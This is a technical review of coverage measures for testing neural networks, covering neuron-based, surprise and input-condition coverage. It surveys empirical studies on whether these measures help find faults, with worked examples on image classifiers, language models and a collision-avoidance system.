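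Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tested how much the order matters in practice by calculating NLC for three image classifiers on each of two collections of photographs, shuffling the test images 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84 and 4.22 percent below the highest. On ImageNet, it was between 7.46 and 10.42 percent below. These differences are much smaller than in the four-test example, but a 10 percent difference could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test sets. Keeping the tests in a fixed order makes the result repeatable, but the choice of order is still arbitrary.

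Latent space class dispersion, the measure that Vekariya and colleagues propose, also lacks the first property, because adding a test can lower it. It is the average distance between the tests' traces and the centre of the training traces for the correct class. Two tests at distances of 4 and 6 give an average of 5, and adding one at a distance of 2 lowers it to 4. Yet its correlation with the share of mutants detected was 0.87, far stronger than that of surprise coverage, so a number can evidently be a useful guide to test quality without being a coverage measure.

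The lack of a maximum matters most to a developer deciding when to stop testing. An NLC of 40 might be nearly as high as the network allows or only a small fraction of that. Yuan and colleagues answer that coverage of neural networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should try to make NLC as high as they can. This is a reasonable defence of NLC as a way to compare tests, but it means that NLC can't serve as an adequacy criterion. Full coverage of ordinary software may also be unattainable, since some code may be impossible to reach, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge, but developers can at least see which lines haven't run and decide whether to test them.

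They trace these failures to two of the eight requirements, that the measure should describe continuous outputs precisely and have no settings. Buckets and thresholds conflict with both, but they provide a fixed list of things to cover. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues think a continuous measure could still have the first two properties, perhaps by measuring the volume that the activations occupy. With one neuron, this could be the distance between its lowest and highest activation. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, the distance is 20. It stays at 20 after adding tests that produce +5 and −5, and the order of the tests doesn't matter. But the distance has no known maximum, and it doesn't increase when new tests produce activations between the two extremes.

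### Adding up neurons and layers

Even as a measure of variety, NLC loses much of what the covariance matrix contains. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compare two cases of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first, neuron 2 has a covariance of 1 with each of the others. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2, and neuron 2 varies independently. The matrix entries add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC is the same for both.

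Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, a single number that reflects the volume over which the activations spread. It is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. In the fan network, the determinant also gives a more sensible result than NLC, because adding (70,70) raises it from 5,926 to 10,000. But for a single neuron the determinant is the variance, so it falls from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example. They accept that the determinant doesn't solve the basic problems. A single neuron whose activation never changes also makes the whole layer's determinant 0. Since many neurons in a large network may stay inactive throughout testing, developers would have to remove them from the calculation first.

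Another problem is that one layer can dominate when the layers' NLC values are added up. In all the networks that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied over 89 percent of the total. Such an imbalance can come from scale alone. Multiplying the fan network's hidden neurons by 10, and dividing the output weights by 10 to compensate, makes the hidden layer's NLC 100 times larger without changing any output. A possible defence of favouring the last layer is that later layers contain more meaningful information, and testers often choose a late layer for surprise adequacy as well.

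Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend reporting coverage separately for each layer, much as ordinary coverage tools report each file, so that one layer's result doesn't obscure the others. But one test set may score higher on the first layer and another on the second, with no obvious way to say which is better overall.

### Test sets that were supposed to be weak

To show that NLC was better than earlier measures, Yuan and colleagues built pairs of test sets and decided in advance which set in each pair should have higher coverage. In one pair, they expected the original 10,000 test images to have higher coverage than 1,000 of those images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. Of the measures they tested, only NLC gave the original set higher coverage, and they took this as evidence for NLC.

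Kim, Humbatova and colleagues doubt that the second kind of set is weak. Altering the images moves them closer to the point where the network would change its answer, and tests near that point are good at revealing small differences between networks. They made such a set for CIFAR-10 and ran it on 101 mutants. It detected 46, and the original test set detected 44. A difference of two mutants in one preliminary experiment is too small to show that altered images are generally better tests, but it makes the assumed ranking an unsafe basis for choosing between coverage measures.

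Their other counterexample is less convincing. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that 10,000 real images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that such sets had very similar average distributions of activations, provided that the 100 images came from across the whole test set. But two sets can have similar averages even if one contains far fewer distinct situations. A hundred well-chosen images may represent the typical mix of activations but omit a case that appears once in 10,000.

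One proposed alternative is to compare measures on a series of test sets, each containing all the tests in the one before. Each set is therefore at least as strong as the last, and researchers can see how much each measure rises when tests that reveal more faults are added.

### Searching for new tests

Guo and colleagues point out that coverage can help a tester judge whether the existing tests for a neural network are sufficient, or guide a tool that generates new ones. NLC is better suited to guiding test generation. The tool changes an existing input, runs the network on the new version and keeps it if NLC rises. It then repeats the process on the inputs it has kept. NLC doesn't need a maximum for this, because the tool only checks whether the score went up.

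Yuan and colleagues report that tests generated this way exposed errors of higher quality and greater variety. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues consider the experiment properly designed and agree that NLC could be useful for this purpose, although it is still a problem that new tests can lower NLC. The order in which two inputs arrive may change which one the tool keeps and searches from. This matters less in a search, where any input that reveals an error is useful, than in deciding whether testing is complete.

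## Whether activation-based coverage finds faults

Activation-based coverage is a good guide to testing only if test sets with higher coverage also reveal more faults. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing from 2019 to May 2025, and the most common subject of these studies is error detection. The results are mostly discouraging for measures that treat neurons one at a time. Surprise coverage, which depends on how far a test's activations are from those of the training data, has done better, but only under some conditions.

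### Early successes and another explanation for them

The papers that proposed the first measures reported evidence in their favour. In a typical experiment, such as the one on surprise coverage, researchers added adversarial examples to a set of ordinary test images. Coverage rose, and they concluded that the measure responds to inputs that reveal errors.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that the second test set is also larger. (This is not the Chen group that studied 231 faults in ordinary software.) They ran 5,000 small colour photographs through the classifier ResNet-20 and measured k-multisection coverage of 58.53 percent. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.83 percent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50 percent. The increase with adversarial examples could therefore come entirely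 from having more tests.

Tools that generate tests for high coverage often search for adversarial examples at the same time. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argues that the errors these tools found probably came from that search and not from the coverage. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space of activations, so a tool that looks for them can succeed whether or not it reaches new parts of that space.

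They also argued that the measures may be too coarse for adversarial errors and too fine for natural ones, meaning errors on unaltered inputs. A tiny change to an input can make the network's answer wrong while most activations stay in the same sections of their ranges, so coverage barely changes. Natural errors are rare. With k = 1,000, the 268 neurons of the digit-recognition network LeNet-5 have 268,000 sections to cover, but the network misclassifies only about 132 of its 10,000 test images. Most of the sections that the test images cover will therefore be covered by images that the network classifies correctly.

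In experiments with natural images, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of errors the network made on it. The experiments were preliminary and appeared in a short paper, so they couldn't settle the question. But any later study that credited coverage with finding errors had to rule out adversarial search and test-set size as the causes.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

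Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised neuron coverage to see how this affected the tests. They started with two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image until the network gets it wrong. They gave each attack a second goal of spreading activity more evenly across the neurons in a layer, so that inactive neurons would fire. A weight set how much this goal counted.

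Harel-Canada and colleagues produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks by varying the attack, the weight and the layer. Four of the networks recognise digits, two classify small photographs and two steer a car. Each test set began as 100 images, divided equally among the classes. For each of the eight networks, two attacks and four neuron coverage thresholds, the researchers calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images the network got wrong, their measure of defect detection. This gave 64 correlations. They also examined how natural the images looked and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

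| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with neuron coverage | Negative correlations of any strength |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For naturalness, they used two automatic scores of image realism and left out the digits, which the scores don't suit. For balance, they used a measure from ecology called evenness:

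evenness = −(p<sub>1</sub> log p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>C</sub> log p<sub>C</sub>) / log C

Here C is the number of classes and p<sub>c</sub> is the share of tests that the network puts in class c. Evenness is 1 if every class gets the same share and 0 if one class gets every test. If a network with ten classes puts half the images in one class and half in another, evenness is 0.30. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so an attack designed to raise coverage tends to push images towards those classes.

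Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to generate an effective test set, but their correlations support only the milder conclusion that the relationship between neuron coverage and defect detection is unpredictable. Of the 64 correlations between the two, 58 percent were weak (below 0.3 in either direction), only one was strongly negative and eight had no value. At every threshold above 0, the average correlation across the networks was between −0.08 and 0.09.

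Both strong positive correlations came from the same digit network under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At threshold 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. The experiment's best evidence for neuron coverage came from the photograph classifier ResNet-56, which had moderate positive correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 in five of its eight results.

The weight on the second goal had a clearer effect. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65 percent of images at a weight of zero, 53 percent at a weight of 1 and 35 percent at 100,000. This decline doesn't show that high coverage is harmful in itself. An attack can change each image only slightly, and it has to use some of that change to spread the activity, so almost any second goal would probably lower its success rate. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and that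 they don't consider neuron coverage useless. They warn against making it the objective of test generation.

The test sets also spanned a fairly narrow range of coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, average neuron coverage rose from 22.8 percent to roughly 27 percent, a relative increase of 17 percent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about test sets with nearly full coverage. Some studies of ordinary software found that coverage mattered only when it was very high, and these results can't rule out the same for neural networks.

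### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues removed the effect of size by comparing test sets with the same number of inputs. They used nine combinations of a network and a dataset, covering digits, photographs, steering and spoken words. For each combination and each way of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They then used Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, to compare the test sets' ranking by coverage with their ranking by share of adversarial inputs.

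The table gives the lowest and highest correlation for three of the seven measures they tested.

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Surprise coverage (likelihood-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.14 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| VGG-16, photographs in 10 classes | −0.25 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, photographs in 10 classes | −0.36 to −0.25 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 0.54 to 0.71 |
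| ResNet-32, photographs in 100 classes | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.25 to −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.34 | −0.11 to 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 to 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Dave, steering | −0.86 to 0.19 | −0.43 to −0.03 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Chauffeur, steering | −0.06 to 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.80 |

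Neuron coverage never reached a correlation of 0.4, the lowest value that Chen and colleagues count as moderate. k-multisection coverage reached 0.4 in one of 29 results. For Chauffeur, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99, so the test sets with the most altered images almost always had the lowest coverage. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training range, was the best of the neuron measures, with a moderate or stronger correlation in five of 29 results.

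Sign-sign coverage, a measure modelled on MC/DC, did no better. Chen and colleagues found it too slow for the full experiment, so they tried it on 200 test sets for VGG-16 and obtained a correlation of −0.54.

Likelihood-based surprise coverage had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine networks, and several correlations were above 0.9. It did poorly on ImageNet and on the photographs in 100 classes, where the networks were right only 65 to 71 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because surprise depends on the class the network predicts, and these networks often predict the wrong one.

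The good results also depend on the upper limit of the surprise scale. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the highest score of any test. They then lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth, as a tester might do to remove irrelevant inputs. For the digit network, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20, it fell to about −0.85. A tester who didn't already know which inputs were adversarial would have no obvious way to choose the right limit.

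### Errors on ordinary inputs

Developers usually care most about the errors a network will make in normal use, and adversarial examples may be a poor substitute for these. Chen and colleagues therefore also built test sets with no adversarial examples and compared coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. Of the 61 correlations they obtained across all seven measures, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. None was moderate or stronger, even for surprise coverage.

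This result is weaker evidence against activation-based coverage than it appears, because random test sets of natural inputs differ little in quality. VGG-16 misclassifies 3.93 percent of its test images, so a random set of 1,000 contains about 39 errors, and most such sets fall within 6 of that number. Ranking them reliably would be difficult even with a good measure. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation.

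According to Guo and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wang and others also compared natural errors with inputs from outside the training distribution. It found that surprise coverage indicated natural errors better than the neuron measures did, which suggests that its success isn't limited to adversarial examples.

Zhou and others used metamorphic testing in 2025, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the network's output and checks that the output stays the same. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road should not change the steering. They compared coverage with the share of tests in which the output changed. Some coverage measures correlated with this share, but the correlation was not stable across datasets, test-set sizes and kinds of change. A developer would therefore have to check the correlation again for each new network before relying on it.

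### Coverage as a guide to generating tests

Coverage could still help a tool decide which new tests to keep. Many studies report that coverage-guided tools find errors, but this doesn't show that the guidance helped. If a tool finds 500 errors by making random changes to 10,000 images, it should be compared with the same tool run without coverage guidance, which might find just as many. Guo and colleagues count 36 studies that measured how many tests or errors a generator produced, but only eight that examined the effect of the coverage guidance.

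*Correlations between deep neural network model coverage criteria and model quality* (2020), by Yan and colleagues, was one of the earlier tests of whether raising coverage improves a network. They used DeepHunter, a tool that alters images by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and kept altered images that the network got wrong and that also raised coverage. They added these to the training data in stages and retrained the network at each stage. Each addition raised the dataset's coverage, but the network's quality did not improve steadily. DeepHunter also revealed fewer errors than projected gradient descent, an attack that calculates which small changes to the pixels will increase the network's error most.

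*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated these experiments and added a larger network, a collection of satellite images and a second gradient-based attack. It confirmed both findings. The attacks again produced higher error rates than the coverage-guided tool (p < 0.001).

That comparison doesn't test coverage fairly, because an attack that uses the network's gradients has precise information about how to cause an error, while DeepHunter makes random changes. Yang and colleagues also ran a more useful comparison. They divided altered images that the network got wrong into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. If coverage identifies more valuable tests, retraining on the first group should produce better networks.

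They found no significant difference on any of 11 measures of quality, including accuracy on adversarial examples and resistance to blurring. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A small advantage remains possible, but they found no sign of one large enough to justify measuring coverage for this purpose.

One of their results is more favourable to coverage-guided tools. Retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not fix the errors that DeepHunter had found, and it lowered the network's accuracy on DeepHunter's images. The same happened when they limited DeepHunter to changes such as adjusting the brightness, contrast or individual pixels. The two methods evidently reveal different weaknesses, so a developer has a reason to use both. But the difference could come from DeepHunter's random changes rather than the coverage guidance, since the experiment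 didn't include a version that made the same changes without using coverage.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner did include such a comparison in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* They used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in crowded scenes. They altered photographs and kept those on which the network's detection score fell to at most 60 percent of its score on the original (30 percent in a stricter version). In some runs, they also required the altered photograph to have higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the network on the photographs they had kept.

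The table shows the average improvement in the detection score, as a percentage of the original network's score.

| Altered photographs used for retraining | Test images | With the coverage condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural changes | adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural changes | corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial changes | unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
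| Adversarial changes | adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial changes | corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Retraining clearly helped, but the coverage condition added no benefit. The networks retrained without it did slightly better in five of the six comparisons. Each kind of change had eight networks with the condition and only two without, so these small differences don't show that the condition is harmful. They do suggest that when a coverage-guided tool produces improvements like these, most of the improvement comes from the altered photographs.

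Testers may also need to decide which of many unlabelled inputs to label first. Several studies in Guo and colleagues' survey compare coverage with the network's own uncertainty for this task. An uncertainty measure ranks an image scored 50% cat and 50% dog above one scored 99% cat. Weiss and others found in 2022 that such a measure did better overall than coverage-based ones, and it is also simpler to calculate. However, Wang and others found that choosing tests to increase distance-based surprise coverage revealed errors sooner than the uncertainty measures did. Surprise coverage may therefore help testers choose what to label, but it is not settled whether it works better than uncertainty.

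### What counts as a fault

Most of these experiments count wrong answers, but many wrong answers can have the same cause. For example, Network B, the braking network with one wrong weight, fails whenever x2 exceeds x1 by more than 1. The table compares three sets of four tests each for this network, with neuron coverage measured on its two hidden neurons at threshold 0.

| Tests | Neuron coverage | Wrong answers |
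|---|---|---|
| (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (1,6) | 50% | 4 of 4 |
| (3,1), (1,3), (1,1), (4,1) | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| (3,1), (4,1), (5,1), (1,1) | 50% | 0 of 4 |

The first set is by far the best by share of wrong answers, even though its coverage is only 50 percent. But its four failures all come from the same weight, and the second set reveals that fault too. The second set also checks braking in the other direction, which the first does not. An experiment that compared coverage with the share of wrong answers would count little of this in coverage's favor.

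Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate errors with different causes, and that earlier studies had the same limitation. Separating them takes a lot of manual work, and nobody has a complete list of the faults in a large trained network. This limitation is a reasonable defence of coverage against some of the negative results, but it isn't positive evidence for coverage. The few studies that plant known faults in networks have not clearly favoured neuron coverage either. Guo and colleagues report that in Jahangirova and Tonella's 2020 comparison, planted faults were more sensitive to differences between test sets than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy.

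Some errors that test generators report may not be real errors. If a tool rotates a handwritten 6 far enough, a network that classifies it as a 9 is arguably right, but the tool keeps the label 6 and records a failure. Guo and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Riccio and Tonella, which used human and automatic checks and found that generated inputs often no longer matched their original labels. A tool that makes larger changes to reach new activations could therefore raise both coverage and the number of reported errors without finding any real fault.

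Other studies measure the quality of the network instead of counting errors. Dong and others examined 100 networks that classify digits and small photographs, and found only a weak correlation between coverage and a network's robustness, which is how well its answers withstand small changes to its input. One of their measures of robustness was the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. In 2024, Zheng and others found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness.

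These findings are weaker evidence against coverage than the studies of errors. Coverage is supposed to describe the tests, and there is little reason to expect a network to be robust or fair just because a test set activates many of its neurons. Even on the same tests, coverage varies greatly with the network's design and the chosen threshold. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured neuron coverage for ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. At a threshold of 0.3, it was 83 percent for the seven-layer LeNet-5 and almost 100 percent for the 54-layer ResNet-50. At 0.9, it was 64 percent for LeNet-5 and 20 percent for ResNet-50.

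The two networks used different sets of images, so the figures don't isolate the effect of depth. But they show that changing the threshold can reverse a ranking, and that a target such as 80 percent neuron coverage would be much harder to meet on some networks than on others.

### Language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five transformer language models and four tasks. The models included ones that mainly analyse text, such as BERT, ones that generate it, such as GPT-2, and ones that combine the two designs, such as T5. The researchers had to leave out the most complex measures because they would take too long to compute on models of this size.

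Ren and colleagues compared inputs that made a model give a wrong answer with noisy inputs, a useful control because any unfamiliar input may produce new activations. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the noisy ones. They conclude that most of the extra coverage came from the inputs being new, not from the errors they caused. The same explanation could account for many of the early successes on images.

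The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues tried 33 configurations, and coverage changed as expected with the variety of the inputs in 26 and with the balance of categories in 30. A tester could therefore use coverage to detect that a large set of prompts is repetitive, but a varied set may still miss the model's faults.

Coverage also helped slightly in guiding test generation. Using single-neuron measures to choose how to alter the inputs increased the number of adversarial examples by 4.56 percent according to the abstract, or 3.35 percent according to the introduction. Ren and colleagues doubt that a gain of this size always justifies recording and analysing so many activations. A developer with limited computing time might find more errors by using it to run additional tests.

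The models in the study are also much smaller than today's leading ones. In addition, a tester needs access to a model's internal activations to measure coverage. People who use a model only through a company's online service don't have that access, although the company does.

It is difficult to decide which outputs are wrong when a model writes long answers. Guo and colleagues note that researchers use different scores for different tasks, such as the share of wrong words in a transcript or the similarity between a generated summary and a reference. These scores work when there is a reference answer. If someone asks for advice or a story, many answers may be acceptable, and a fluent answer can contain a serious factual error. Researchers will need a reliable way to recognise faults in such tasks before they can tell whether higher coverage helps to find them.

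## Coverage of inputs and operating conditions

A tester can also ignore a network's activations and count the situations that the tests include. This count depends only on the inputs and operating conditions, so it stays the same when developers retrain the network or change its layers. Gaps are also easier to understand. If no test combines rain with low sun, the tester knows to add one, but testers usually don't know what to do about a neuron that never became active.

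### Listing the conditions

Testers can start with the operational design domain (ODD), written as a list of parameters with a range for each. The list for a delivery vehicle might include rain, light, temperature, road surface and speed. Testers then divide each range into bins, such as five speed bins of 10 km/h each.

The simplest measure is the share of bins that at least one test has reached. Full coverage by this measure is very easy to achieve. With ten parameters of five bins each, five tests can reach all 50 bins, because each test can use a new bin for every parameter. But many failures occur only when two or more conditions are present at once. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues give two examples from accidents involving automated vehicles in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. In one, two factors, a white truck and a bright sky behind it, caused a camera to miss the truck.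 In the other, three factors, the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun, caused sensors to miss street signs, lane markings and pedestrians.

The fan network has a fault of this kind. Its setting is too high whenever both temperature sensors are above 50. If a tester divides each sensor's range at 50, two tests can cover all four bins without putting both sensors above 50 at the same time. A tester who requires every combination of the two sensors' bins has to include a test with both above 50, and any such test exposes the fault.

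### Pairs and triples

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all combinations of t parameter values that appear in at least one test. Kuhn and others at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed it for ordinary software, where testing every full combination is usually impossible. The method relies on the assumption that most failures depend on only a few conditions at once. With n parameters of v values each, the number of combinations to cover is

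C(n, t) × v<sup>t</sup>

For ten parameters of five values each, there are C(10, 2) = 45 ways to choose two parameters and 25 pairs of values for each choice, so 1,125 pairs in all. The last column of the table shows how much 100 randomly chosen tests would cover on average.

| What the tests must cover | Combinations | Combinations in one test | Minimum number of tests | Covered by 100 random tests |
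|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (t = 2) | 1,125 | 45 | 25 | 98.3% |
| Triples (t = 3) | 15,000 | 120 | 125 | 55.2% |
| All ten parameters (t = 10) | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 | 0.001% |

Covering every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, because any two parameters have 25 pairs of values and each test can contain only one of them. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests for the same reason.

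With ten parameters of five values each, covering every pair of values takes somewhat more than 25 tests. Each test covers 45 pairs, so 25 tests could cover all 1,125 only if no pair appeared twice, which means that any two tests could have the same value for at most one parameter. But each value would appear in five tests, giving 50 matching pairs of tests for each parameter and 500 for all ten. Since 25 tests form only 300 pairs, some tests would have to match on more than one parameter. In practice, a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all the pairs of values.

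This is far fewer than 9,765,625 tests, but the reduction depends on the assumption about failures. The assumption is plausible for hand-written software, where a single decision rarely has many conditions. It is less certain for neural networks, whose outputs usually depend on all the inputs together. If a network fails only when four conditions coincide, tests that cover every triple might miss the failure.

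Some combinations can't occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C. Testers have to remove these from the total, or they can't reach 100 percent coverage. This is much easier than finding impossible targets among neurons, because the parameters have physical meanings and an engineer can often tell which values exclude each other.

A more serious weakness is that the measure includes only parameters that somebody thought of. For example, a network might learn to misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker. If stickers aren't on the list, an engineer could reach 100 percent coverage by testing every combination of weather, light, speed and road type without including one. Tests recorded on real roads might include a sticker by chance, but that wouldn't change the coverage. If one sign in 1,000 has such a sticker, 125 tests with one randomly chosen sign each have about a 12 percent chance of including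 at least one.

### A collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to cover every combination of bins instead of only pairs or triples. EASA's guidance calls for complete coverage of the ODD but doesn't say how to demonstrate it. According to Stefani and colleagues, an earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace divided an ODD into subspaces but judged by eye whether each one contained enough examples. They wanted a number and a list of gaps, so they set out five steps:

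1. Merge related parameters where this hides no important difference, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or that pose no danger.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Check which of the remaining combinations the tests have reached, and write new tests for the others.

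Coverage is the fraction of the remaining combinations that are reached, and it has to be 100 percent. Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They skipped the first step because the system has only five parameters, and they divided each parameter into bins of equal width instead of varying the width with criticality.

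| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two parameters, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, to a single bin each leaves 192,000, a cut of 99.7 percent. The vertical speed didn't vary because the other aircraft flew level in all the scenarios. The previous advice was dropped because it keeps the system's advice consistent from moment to moment and does not describe the positions of the aircraft.

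They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in time. They counted a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as dangerous. The aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest relative altitude that still matters is therefore

h<sub>max</sub>(τ) = the smaller of 1,500 and 100 + 53.3τ feet

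With 10 seconds left, this is about 633 feet. With more than about 26 seconds left, the whole range matters. A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules cut the 192,000 combinations by about 60 percent, to 76,416.

The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 percent. The two rules had removed 4,454 of those, so the data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining combinations, or 2.62 percent. The low figure isn't surprising, because Stefani and colleagues had not collected the data for this purpose, but it shows that a very large dataset can repeat the same situations hundreds of times. The method also lists the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

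Stefani and colleagues say that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination. The altitude limit is well founded as long as the other aircraft flies level, and they explain how to adjust it if both aircraft can manoeuvre. Their other reductions are harder to defend. For example, an aircraft descending away from one above it is safe only if the system doesn't interfere. A faulty network might advise a climb and send the aircraft back towards the other one, but a test set could reach 100 percent coverage without including any such encounter.

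Dropping the previous advice is also risky. In the related system ACAS Xu, the previous advice helps determine which network runs, so testers who put all previous advice in one bin could reach full coverage without running some of the networks.

Combinatorial coverage would let testers keep all five parameters with fewer tests. The original bins have 19,280 pairs, and covering them takes at least 6,000 tests. But covering pairs alone would be too weak here, since the danger depends on altitude, vertical speed and time together. A sensible compromise would cover all the remaining combinations of those three, plus every pair that involves the previous advice.

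### Changes of behaviour inside a bin

A bin counts as covered after one test, so the measure relies on the assumption that the system behaves much the same throughout the bin. This assumption can fail for the braking network, which should brake if its two readings differ by more than 1. Suppose a tester divides each reading's range, 0 to 10, into ten bins and runs one test at the centre of each of the 100 combinations.

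Network B, which never brakes when x2 is larger, fails 36 of the 100 tests. Network C, which brakes only if the readings differ by more than 1.9, passes them all. Network C is wrong only when the difference is more than 1 and no more than 1.9, and no test falls in that range because the two readings at the centre of each bin differ by a whole number. It fails on 15.4 percent of inputs even though coverage is 100 percent.

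With 20 bins for each reading, there are 400 combinations. In 34 of them the centres differ by 1.5, and network C fails all 34 tests. But a tester can't know beforehand that ten bins are too few and 20 are enough. Choosing a random point in each bin, instead of the centre, would almost certainly expose this fault even with ten bins. A fault that affects one input in a million would probably still go undetected.

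Testers of ordinary software deal with this by testing close to the values named in the requirement, such as an altitude of 2,500. That would work for network C, because its requirement names the difference of 1. It is less reliable for a network that recognises pedestrians, because the requirement doesn't say at what light level the answer should change from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian". The network can also change its answer at points that correspond to nothing in the requirement. Stefani and colleagues accept that reaching a bin shows only that someone tested it, not that the network behaves correctly there. They consider coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

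### Images and other inputs without parameters

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions around a camera fairly well, but not the pictures it takes. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Treating each pixel as a test parameter would not work, because almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, and a pair of pixels gives little information about whether a digit is thick, slanted or badly written.

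Byun and Rayadurgam suggested a way round this in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020). Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so a second neural network can learn a short description of them, and testers can measure coverage over that description. They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from the list. Training also pushes each number towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so testers can easily divide its range into sections that hold equal shares of the data.

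Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define coverage for a description of d numbers, each divided into k sections:

coverage = (combinations of sections that the tests reach) / k<sup>d</sup>

An example with d = 2 and k = 10 has 100 combinations. The test set contained 45 of 49 digit images, with every 2 and 6 deliberately left out, and it covered 34 combinations. Given some of the uncovered combinations, the decoder produced pictures of 2s and 6s, so a tester could see what was missing. Activation-based measures provide no equally convenient way to see this.

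The number of combinations grows exponentially with d. Byun and colleagues used d = 7 in their main experiment, with k = 5 or k = 6, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 combinations. They limited each test set to 10,000 inputs, so coverage could not exceed 12.8 percent for k = 5 or 3.6 percent for k = 6. They therefore used the measure to choose tests, not to decide when to stop testing.

They went through a large pool of inputs in random order and kept each one that reached a new combination. They did this for nine networks, three for each of three tasks, and compared the results with random selection. They also went through the pool in order of the network's uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain inputs. The table shows the share of chosen tests that revealed a failure. The coverage figures are for k = 6.

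| Task | Random choice | Coverage | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 11% | 7–8% | 31–41% | 25–29% |
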